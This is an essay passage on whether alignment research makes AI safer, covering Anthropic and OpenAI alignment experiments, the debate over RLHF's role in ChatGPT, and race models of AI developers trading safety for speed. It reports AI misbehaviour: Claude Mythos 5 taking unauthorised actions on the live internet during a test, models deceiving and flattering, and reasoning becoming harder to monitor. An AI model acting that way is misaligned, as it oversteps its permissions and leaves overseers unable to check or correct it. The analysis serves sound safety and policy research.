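Even so, Anthropic doesn't fully understand why its methods work. In another experiment, researchers trained models on roughly 12,000 stories in which AIs showed good "mental health" by setting healthy boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to other training documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though many were about situations as minor as an awkward conversation. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychology mattered or whether any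 stories about kind AIs would have worked as well. That makes it hard to predict whether the method will work on a much more capable model.

In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values, so a developer who looked only at that final stage could not tell which values a model had learned.

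Researchers make faster progress on failures they can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The agents significantly reduced all ten, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also carried over to larger models and to a test that the agents hadn't trained against. A company can now use computing power to make this kind of progress. But the agents needed a score to optimize, and nobody has a reliable score for some of the most important questions, such as what information a model has but leaves out of its answers.

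Some failures are also becoming harder to detect. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and Lindsey warns that this may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues reported their more encouraging results, Lindsey, from the same company, also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

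In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes this and similar incidents partly to two alignment problems it had already described.

Present models may still be mostly aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025). Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic, and that nobody has solved the problem of aligning superintelligent AI.

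So anyone who intends to build such a system safely needs knowledge that doesn't yet exist, whatever their incentives. That need doesn't prove companies would use the knowledge if it were expensive. Anthropic's best result here was cheap to adopt, so it doesn't show what the company would have done if the better method had doubled its costs or delayed a launch by a year.

Someone who thinks incentives decide could also argue that incentives explain why the knowledge is missing. If companies had spent as much on alignment as on making models more capable, they might have better methods by now. Money can't buy every discovery, but Chen and colleagues' agents reduced ten problems, which suggests that it can buy quite a few. A developer that lacks a reliable method can also wait until it has one. Ignorance explains why a model is unreliable, but if a company knows its methods are unreliable and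 releases the model anyway, it must have some other reason for not waiting.

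## The case that a finding's effect depends on who uses it

A company that knows its model is unreliable might use a better alignment method to make its next release safer. It might also use the method to release something more powerful sooner, as developers do in some models of an AI race. People who hold the third position expect both responses, so they don't think anyone can judge a finding without knowing who will use it.

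In 2024, a researcher who had followed debates about catastrophic AI risk for some fifteen years made this case in an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Many technical researchers want to work in a field that is certain to help humanity, because they could then ignore corporate ethics and geopolitics. The researcher thought that no field offers this certainty, not even alignment or safety. If an AI reliably does what its user intends, a user can have it help build an unsafe AI, and programmers already use AI coding assistants to develop new AI systems. Companies also benefit from this reliability almost immediately. They can ship products faster because the AI does what customers want, and build better in-house tools because it does what their developers want.

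The author didn't oppose alignment research, or even speed, and was pleased that OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public quickly, because people could then begin to understand what AI can do. The author advised working out who will receive an idea, and what they will do with it, before assuming that it will help.

One reader compared this to pointing out that ball bearings aren't perfect spheres. Engineers can treat them as spheres and their machines still work, and "alignment research helps" might be a good enough approximation too. Another reader suggested that AIs nobody can control might be a much bigger danger than AIs that obey the wrong people. If so, work on obedience is a good bet even though some people will misuse it. A field can indeed help on average without being certain to help, but to estimate the average, a researcher has to guess how many users are careful, how many are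 reckless and how much each can do. That requires some picture of the users, which is what the author was asking for.

A third reader proposed an exception for public demonstrations of danger and tests for dangerous abilities. These are probably safer than most research, but their effect still depends on the audience, since some officials who see how powerful AI could be may want it for themselves.

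### Problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) gives a more specific reason why good research might do harm. Company leaders and policymakers can see and understand legible problems, so they are unlikely to release an AI while those problems remain unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so these decision-makers may release an AI without solving them. Solving the legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones.

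The idea came to Wei Dai after learning that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Wei Dai had often asked for more philosophers in the field but felt bad about this without knowing why, and concluded that the field needed people working on problems that leaders couldn't yet see.

Suppose researchers will solve the legible problems in 6 years, or 4 with extra effort, and the illegible ones in 8. These invented numbers illustrate how much depends on what leaders do.

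| What leaders do | Ordinary effort on legible problems | Extra effort on legible problems |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until they can see no open problem | They deploy in year 6, with work on illegible problems 2 years short | They deploy in year 4, with that work 4 years short |
| Deploy in year 5 regardless | Legible problems are still open, and work on illegible ones is 3 years short | Legible problems are solved, and work on illegible ones is 3 years short |

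If leaders wait, the extra effort takes two years away from work on the illegible problems. If they deploy in year 5 regardless, it takes no time away from that work and makes the system they deploy safer.

A researcher who doesn't know whether leaders will wait has to weigh both cases. Suppose each missing year of work on illegible problems adds 4 percentage points to the chance of disaster, and leaving the legible problems open adds 10. Extra effort on the legible problems then adds 8 points if leaders wait, because two years of work on illegible problems are lost, and removes 10 if they don't. The effort is worthwhile unless the chance that leaders will wait is above about 56%.

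### Would they wait?

A commenter on Wei Dai's post used the term "halt assumption" for the idea that leaders will hold back an AI while they can see an unsolved safety problem in it. The commenter doubted it, because anyone can see unsolved alignment problems now and companies haven't stopped. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another commenter expected companies under competitive pressure to release a system even if someone clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophic safety failures.

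Wei Dai's argument assumes that leaders respond to what they know. If companies ignore every warning, solving the problems behind the warnings can't make them go any faster. People who think incentives decide outcomes will share his doubts about research, but his argument fits a mistake theorist's view better than a conflict theorist's.

Wei Dai replied that the argument still works if "legible problems" means only those that delay a release. For most companies, these include a chatbot that says it wants to cause human extinction or helps terrorists build biological weapons. Wei Dai suggested that the most important one for xAI is probably "wokeness". This narrower version answers the objection, since even a selfish company may hold back a product that would embarrass it, but it applies to much less research. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was very unlikely to delay a model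 because of weaknesses in its constitution. Without Carlsmith's help, the constitution would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

In a 2026 discussion of *What just happened?*, a related argument was that outsiders gain little by fixing visible problems early, because companies will fix them themselves after incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Someone replied that a problem can be visible enough for a company to want to fix it, but not visible enough for the world to pause until it does. Fixing such a problem early makes systems safer, and nobody was going to wait for the fix anyway. Most of today's known alignment problems seem to be of this kind.

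It is also hard to tell which illegible problems are important. Wei Dai at first gave no examples, expecting most readers to dismiss any example as unreal, and later published a list. One commenter suggested gradual disempowerment, which some researchers find obvious and others don't consider a problem once AI is under control. A sceptic warned that the more legible problems might also be the more important ones, in which case the advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to "navel-gazing". Problems also tend to become easier to solve as they become visible, because researchers can then experiment on them. Someone who leaves a problem as soon as leaders notice it may therefore leave just when progress becomes possible.

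Wei Dai attributes to Christiano the further counterargument that researchers sometimes have to solve a legible problem before a less legible one. By aligning present models, for example, they might gain the knowledge and skills to align models too capable for people to supervise. In the example above, suppose researchers can't do the last four years of work on the illegible problems until they have solved the legible ones. Leaders deploy in year 6 with ordinary effort and in year 4 with extra effort, but four years of work remain in both cases. The extra effort therefore doesn't increase the work left at deployment, even though leaders wait.

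How far this helps depends on how much of the later work has to wait for the earlier work. Wei Dai questions whether it is as much as Christiano thinks, and asks whether there are still less legible problems that researchers could work on now. For instance, researchers may be able to study what people ought to value without first having a well-behaved chatbot.

### Useful before it can be trusted

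Krueger's "ditch of danger", the stage at which an AI is useful enough to deploy but not safe enough to trust, raises a similar worry without assuming a halt. Leaders can deploy a product once it works, even if it isn't safe. Nobody would buy an AI agent that ignored its instructions on one task in three, so it would do no harm. If alignment research reduced the failures to one in a thousand and businesses then gave the agent a million tasks a day, a thousand would go wrong daily. If further research reduced the failures to one in a billion, a task would go wrong about once every three years at the same volume.

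The first improvement made the world less safe, but the second then made it much safer. So whether alignment research helps depends partly on whether developers keep funding it once customers are satisfied.

Even after this stage, it matters whom the AI obeys. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger writes that if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter, many people would immediately start exploiting flaws in laws and customs that they aren't clever enough to exploit now. AI that obeys its users might have a similar effect, though Krueger allows that people might adapt if the change came smoothly enough. If only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, woke up a million times smarter, the danger would be an extreme concentration of power, and AI that obeys its developer could lead to that. A researcher who makes AI more obedient makes both outcomes more feasible, but the company decides whose instructions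 come first.

### From human feedback to ChatGPT

These arguments are mostly about the future, but one alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has already had a large effect. RLHF, which Jessica Dai compared to a focus group, trains models on people's choices between answers. Christiano did foundational work on it while at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Christiano and others justified the work as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to check AIs more capable than themselves.

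Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* that the main result of alignment researchers' work was to help create ChatGPT, whose launch in 2022 brought many billions of dollars into AI. RLHF began with agents learning simple behaviours in toy environments. OpenAI then applied it to language models in a series of papers that ended with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions much better. Ngo thinks that someone with enough foresight who cared only about making AI more capable would have done almost the same work.

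A second project, WebGPT, let a model browse the internet. John Schulman, who worked on it, argued that it would help safety because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. By 2022, OpenAI had a question-and-answer system trained with human feedback, but its browsing didn't work reliably. Someone around the team at the time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

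Much the same happened at the other two leading companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model and then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research, but the work was also important for Gemini. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." In its first paper, Anthropic proposed to study alignment by training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. General-purpose assistants of that kind barely existed, so its researchers had to build one before they could align it.

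This history weakens the argument that somebody else would have built ChatGPT anyway. According to Ngo, the most likely alternative was another group of alignment researchers, who were telling themselves the same thing. If the groups had agreed to hold back, each would have had much less of an excuse to go ahead.

But the history doesn't show that the work was bad for the world. Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI did harm, because nobody can reliably judge consequences on that scale. Instead, Ngo accuses researchers of using weak arguments to justify what they wanted to do for other reasons, such as prestige, and their colleagues of being too polite to say so. Ngo accepts part of the blame, having joined OpenAI largely for those reasons.

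### Would it have happened anyway?

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stood by the decision to work on RLHF but denied that all such research is automatically good. The post appeared about two months after ChatGPT's release, and its critics thought it greatly understated what RLHF had contributed.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that OpenAI could have made a product very similar to ChatGPT with supervised training, in which a model imitates examples of good conversations. Direct comparisons between a version of GPT-3.5 trained this way and one trained with RLHF suggested real but modest differences. Christiano thought ChatGPT drew so much attention mainly because the public didn't know how good language models had become, and that people would have found out eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

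Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. ChatGPT came out about two and a half years after GPT-3, and Habryka thought Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, was the only other company focused on AI capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system. That overlooks DeepMind's Sparrow, although Irving, who led the work on it, had also come from OpenAI. Habryka also remembered RLHF researchers saying, before ChatGPT, that their work mattered because others probably wouldn't do it. Christiano denied having held quite that view. But anyone who did hold it can't consistently take credit for RLHF's benefits on that basis and then avoid blame for its harms by saying that somebody else would have developed it.

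Both sides appeal to evidence that is weaker than it first looks. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. RLHF therefore seems to have improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. However, OpenAI wrote only "GPT-3", and Ngo added that this model had received supervised training. If it hadn't, we can't tell from the comparison which kind of training made the difference. The smaller model had also learned from the preferences of people like those who judged it. When someone raised this point, Ngo agreed that accounting for it might greatly reduce the advantage.

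The other main example is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. It became notorious for hostile and bizarre replies. Habryka thought it showed that a chatbot without RLHF couldn't be a viable product. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant pages for it to find, while ChatGPT couldn't search the web at that time. Sydney is some evidence that RLHF mattered commercially, but comparing it with ChatGPT doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

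Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano first called this unreasonable, but accepted that it might be right once Habryka explained that it was 2% to 5% of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano thought the release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT was more likely to go directly into building AGI and that there was some chance the release had set off a much faster race. These estimates cover the whole release of ChatGPT, and RLHF was responsible for only part of its success.

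Christiano conceded a different mistake. The more advanced oversight methods that RLHF was meant to prepare for needed models roughly a hundred times larger than expected, so researchers could have let others develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on ideas they could test on small models. Christiano also thought the case against safety researchers helping to train large language models was stronger than the case against their developing RLHF. According to Ngo, Christiano had opposed the plan to scale up those models inside OpenAI.

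Christiano had another defence, which applies even if RLHF did speed things up. Holding back a useful method creates an "overhang" of unused potential. People underestimate AI for longer, and progress is more sudden when they catch up. Suppose using the method leads to nearly dangerous systems in year 10 and dangerous ones in year 13, while holding it back would lead to them in years 12 and 13½. Using it brings the danger half a year closer but doubles the time for studying systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones, from a year and a half to three years.

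That would be a good trade if the numbers were right, but people can easily choose numbers that give the answer they want. Ngo observes that safety researchers have used the argument to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would limit the pace later. Computer chips were the last limit left, and AI companies are now spending enormous sums on them. Krueger also rejects the argument, saying that the biggest jump will come when developers stop waiting for people to discuss results and let AI improve itself, and that using up spare hardware early does little to prevent that jump.

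### Set against the benefits

Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, gave the most useful reply to *What just happened?*. Marks said he would have made most of the choices Christiano made, is following a similar policy now, and would stop if it turned out to have made things worse. Marks agreed that many of Ngo's examples had sped up AI. Since the most visible faults in AI products are often alignment faults, almost any progress on alignment will help sell those products. In Marks's view, Ngo had counted the harm from speeding up AI but simply assumed that the benefits were close to zero.

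Marks listed ways the situation is better than it could have been. Present AIs could do a great deal of damage but mostly refrain. Many write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks without a checkable answer, such as investigating how another AI behaves. Marks credited much of this to the decision to build AI from language models, which safety researchers encouraged. Marks also defended starting with RLHF on scientific grounds. If researchers had gone straight to a more complicated method and it had worked, they couldn't have known whether the new part was helping or whether ordinary human feedback would have been enough.

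Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but attributed most of that to luck. Yudkowsky, who is usually very critical of work like RLHF, had praised one of the early RLHF papers for measuring how far the method could be pushed before it broke down. Learning this moved Ngo slightly towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time" and only looked bad in hindsight.

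Marks offered an analogy that they both found helpful. Some engineers work on making weapons more accurate because they want fewer civilians to die, knowing that their work will also make their army more effective. Whether they save lives depends on how the army uses the new accuracy. It might fight the same war with fewer deaths, or start a war it would otherwise have avoided.

Marks suggested that researchers in this position ask whether they would be glad for every AI developer to have their results. If so, they probably aren't just helping their own employer to win. This is a sensible test of motives, but a result that passes it can still speed everyone up. Marks also admits to publishing less than before. Some of the newer work makes models more commercially valuable, and publishing it would mean arguing with colleagues who care more about winning or who don't want to help competitors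 move faster.

Even if everyone accepted the estimates of 1 to 16 weeks, they still wouldn't know whether RLHF had done more good than harm. For the roughly 300 alignment researchers of 2023, that loss equals 6 to 92 person-years of work. If ChatGPT's fame brought a hundred more people into the field for a year each, it made up for even the larger loss. But the lost weeks come off the end of the period, when there will be more researchers and they will know more, so the loss could be greater. Governments lose the same weeks, although ChatGPT may also have made them pay attention earlier.

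More historical research could settle how Microsoft trained Sydney or which model OpenAI compared with InstructGPT, but not what companies would have built if alignment researchers had stayed away, or whether those systems would have been harder to control. Ngo would like the field to treat any defence that relies on such counterfactuals as an excuse, unless the person making it has shown unusual integrity, for example by criticising an employer in public. One commenter objected that people deciding what to work on must compare what might happen if they act with what might happen if they don't. Critics face the same difficulty, since they can't say that RLHF made the world more dangerous without some idea of how dangerous it would have been otherwise.

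## What race models and an experiment show

Suppose a new alignment method would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 10% if developers kept working at the same speed. Developers notice that each step is safer, so they move faster, and the risk rises to 16%. The method still lowers the risk, but by four percentage points instead of ten. If developers had sped up until the risk reached 22%, the method would have done harm.

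Researchers can use a mathematical model to work out how self-interested developers would respond if safety research improved and nothing else changed. They can't observe this directly, because they can't rerun the past few years without RLHF to see how much of its benefit developers traded for speed. Taking more risk because an activity has become safer is known as risk compensation. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, people who wear seatbelts or bicycle helmets usually lose only part of the benefit this way. AI developers may lose more of it, because they are competing with rivals.

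### Why a team skimps on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with e = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

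Say there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep trimming until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

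s = µ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. Two teams with half as much enmity (e = 0.5) take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues left alignment research out of the model, but one kind is easy to add. If a new method halves the ground a team loses for each unit of safety, this has the same effect as doubling µ, and the five teams' risk falls from 80% to 60%. Lowering the alignment tax never makes things worse in this model, because the teams are all building the same AI and can't use the improvement to build a more powerful and more dangerous one.

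### When better methods help

Real companies choose how powerful a system to build. Robert Trager and colleagues included that choice in a 2022 model, which Modeling Cooperation made into an interactive web tool. In the model, an alignment breakthrough makes every system a company might build safer, but it also makes building a riskier system with a better chance of beating the competition worthwhile. In some cases the two effects cancel out, and years after the breakthrough companies are deploying systems as risky as before.

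The exception is a company that already builds the most powerful system it practically can. It can't use added safety to push performance further, so any improvement in safety lowers the risk. Oddly, this means small safety improvements help most when companies are reckless. Companies that hold back somewhat have room to speed up, so only a large improvement is sure to help. Modeling Cooperation adds that research can even raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that probably don't apply in practice.

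The model also assumes that safety research doesn't raise the limit on performance. If Ngo is right about how RLHF led to ChatGPT, that assumption has failed at least once. Companies at the limit could then use some of the improvement for speed, though Modeling Cooperation expects them to use less of it that way than companies that had been holding back.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked what happens as computing power gets cheaper. Each developer divides its computing between performance and safety:

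performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (computing for safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

The developer with better performance is more likely to win, and a disaster hurts everyone. The key parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as systems become more capable. Suppose α and β are both ½, the odds of avoiding disaster are 4 to 1, and a developer quadruples its computing for both safety and performance. If θ = 2, the odds fall to 2 to 1, so the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 33%. If θ = ½, the odds improve to about 5.7 to 1, and the chance of disaster falls to 15%.

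For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper computing lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β and raises it when θ is smaller. They checked this by computer for many values but did not prove it. If the result holds, some alignment research is worth much more than the rest. A technique that works equally well on every model raises A, but if θ is high, further growth in computing still lowers safety. A method that keeps working as models get stronger lowers θ and may reverse the trend. Lindsey warns that alignment training often generalizes poorly, which suggests that methods of the second kind are still scarce.

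If one developer gets cheaper computing than the other, the effect in the model depends on the size of the discount. A big enough discount makes disaster very unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured developer has room to be careful. A small discount can make disaster more likely, even when it goes to the more cautious developer, because the other one cuts corners to keep up. This is a problem for the strategy of helping a careful company stay slightly ahead.

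### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three equally matched labs. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. The danger at any moment is

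λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here λ is the monthly rate of catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and F is how capable the models are. The term h(F) is the danger from having such models in use, and k(F) × speed is the danger from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. In Gan's baseline, a lab that spends 5% of its computing on safety adds about 1.03 to S in a year, which multiplies all later danger by 0.36, or by 0.13 after two such years.

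The case for slowing down depends on safety research being productive. Delay gives safety knowledge time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also adds months in which dangerous models are in use. If safety research taught people nothing, delay would only add exposure, and in Gan's baseline labs would not slow down even under a common rule that limited all of them at once.

| What the labs do | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
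|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the market | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Follow the common rule that is best for them jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Follow the best common rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The labs race even though they know the danger. If one lab finished a month later, everyone's chance of survival would rise from 25% to about 25.7%, a relative increase of 2.75%. That lab would lose 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money would arrive later, and another 2.5% because a rival would be more likely to win the market. The gain and the loss are equal, so the lab has no reason to wait. If all three labs waited a month, the chance of survival would rise to just over 27%, no lab would lose its place, and each would lose only the 0.25%.

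Labs in this model race this hard because each wants to win and counts only a third of the danger it adds. Risk falls to 12% if labs no longer want to win, and to 33% if they still want to win but count all the danger their own research adds. Neither cause alone would make them race this hard, since each makes the other's effect worse.

Gan then raised every lab's spending on safety from 5% of computing to 25%. The labs responded by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell from 75.0% to 53.6%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, it was 4.1%. Five times as much safety computing removes 21 percentage points of risk, while a common rule with no extra safety computing removes 69. (The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects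 it to leave the race as fast as before.)

The 53.6% is less believable because the labs spend 25% of their computing on safety and 75% on capabilities, which leaves nothing for customers. This doesn't hurt them in Gan's model, where labs earn nothing along the way and only the value they hold at the end counts. Real companies need customers to pay for their chips, so they probably couldn't speed up that much.

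Gan also tests the effect of better research more directly, by keeping safety spending at 5% but making each month of safety research more productive.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs kept their old speed | Risk after labs respond |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 44% |

The faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain, much less than the 60% in the example at the start of this section. These figures don't support the view that alignment research is pointless because developers will go faster. Worse research doesn't slow the labs down. When Gan made alignment research a quarter less productive, the labs moved as much computing as possible into capabilities because waiting had become less useful, and the risk rose to 89%.

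### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are judgements rather than measurements. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research, then calculated how much a head start would have to matter for them to choose this. A one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals would have to raise a lab's chance of winning the market from a third to 55%. Because the model assumes that labs are racing, it can show what would follow from a race but not whether one is happening.

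If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it to 3.8%. But the desire to win then explains 44% of the difference between racing and the common rule, down from 65%. Both percentages are averages over the two orders in which the two forces can be removed.

No value of a head start makes the labs in the model settle on 50% if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%, which is below the second limit. Those surveys weren't about a full-speed race, so the right figure for the model could be higher. Below that limit the labs would still hurry, but impatience and disregard for other people's losses would be enough to explain it.

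The common rule in the table also shouldn't be read as a recommendation. Spending 0.06% of computing on capability research for almost six years is close to a halt. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, what the public would lose by waiting for better AI, and the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone but the labs. The model assumes the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, which many people who worry about superintelligence would dispute.

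### Responding to rivals

Each of the three labs in Gan's model chooses one level of research and keeps to it. If one lab drops to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That fall is only 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about what one firm can do. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly can lead its competitors to slow down too, and sometimes all of them end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals' response to a small act of restraint depends on the ratio of the prize for winning to the rest of a lab's value. With three labs, rivals slow down if the ratio is above three and speed up if it is below three. Gan's baseline ratio is exactly three. Nobody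 has measured this ratio for real companies, so we can't tell from theory alone whether a small unilateral slowdown would make rivals slow down or speed up.

The two models give more similar results on the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. In Gan's baseline, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four, which is one argument against spreading AI development more widely. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms with enough competitors race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one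 that wins".

Rivals have more options when they can react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can at any moment change how fast they develop their technology. Safety advances at a constant fraction of their top speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety.

To illustrate the effect of faster safety research with invented numbers, suppose a year at top speed raises a firm's profits by about 20%, a rival's year at top speed lowers them by about 10%, and being ahead of safety carries a constant risk of 3% a year.

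| Speed of safety research, as a share of top development speed | Firms can only race if the yearly risk is below | Permanent racing stops being stable if the risk is above | Result at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% | They race |
| 80% | 2% | 4% | They may race or keep pace with safety |
| 90% | 1% | 2% | They can keep pace with safety, and racing isn't stable |

Better safety research slows the race in this model, because firms that wait for it don't have to wait as long. This is the opposite of risk compensation. But if the danger grows in proportion to how far the leader is ahead of safety research, racing stays stable at some levels of risk even when that research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

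At 80% in the table, both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. Each must expect the other to slow down too, and to start racing if it catches its rival cheating, so each needs to see what the other is doing. If firms can hide new models for a year, one that cheats gets a year's head start. Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk is low, restraint is unstable however open the firms are. When risk is high, it can survive any delay in detecting cheating. In between, restraint may hold only if the delay is short enough, so outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could help sustain it by detecting cheating sooner.

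Armstrong and colleagues had found that information about capabilities raises the risk of disaster, the opposite of Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion. With two bitter rivals and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither knows how capable either team is and 67% if both know. In a later model, from *Information in Risky Technology Races*, public knowledge of capabilities is again better, at least in the early, uncertain stages. Much of the disagreement between Armstrong's model and Fudenberg and Koh's comes from timing. Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, so a leader who learns that a rival is close can only respond by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond for years, which seems closer to how AI companies behave.

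Gan takes openness further and supposes that every lab publishes every capability finding immediately. No lab can get ahead, and every lab faces the full danger created by all the labs' research, so they choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they release. Gan also assumes that three labs pooling their findings advance no faster than one lab working alone at the same rate. If pooling sped them up, as scientists usually hope, publication would look much less safe.

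### An experiment with volunteers

All of these models assume that developers calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people play. Pairs of volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

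Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who made unsafe choices half the time would face a 30% risk.

The researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance, failed. People in the 90% group did not play noticeably safer than people in the 60% group, and a separate test of how much each person liked risk did not predict who would play unsafe.

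Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. After a rival made an unsafe choice, the odds that a player would do the same in the next round were about 80% to 90% higher. This kind of copying can spread one company's shortcut to all the others. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again on new volunteers. The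 researchers also built a model in which successful strategies spread, but it fitted the results best when success hardly affected which strategies spread, so it adds little support.

An experiment with paired volunteers can show that ordinary people sometimes respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, even with little at stake and no investors, but not how often a company would. A company has lawyers, a reputation and months to decide, and its leaders got their jobs partly by being competitive. The experiment also left out the shared catastrophe that is central to the formal models, because an unsafe player endangered only their own winnings.

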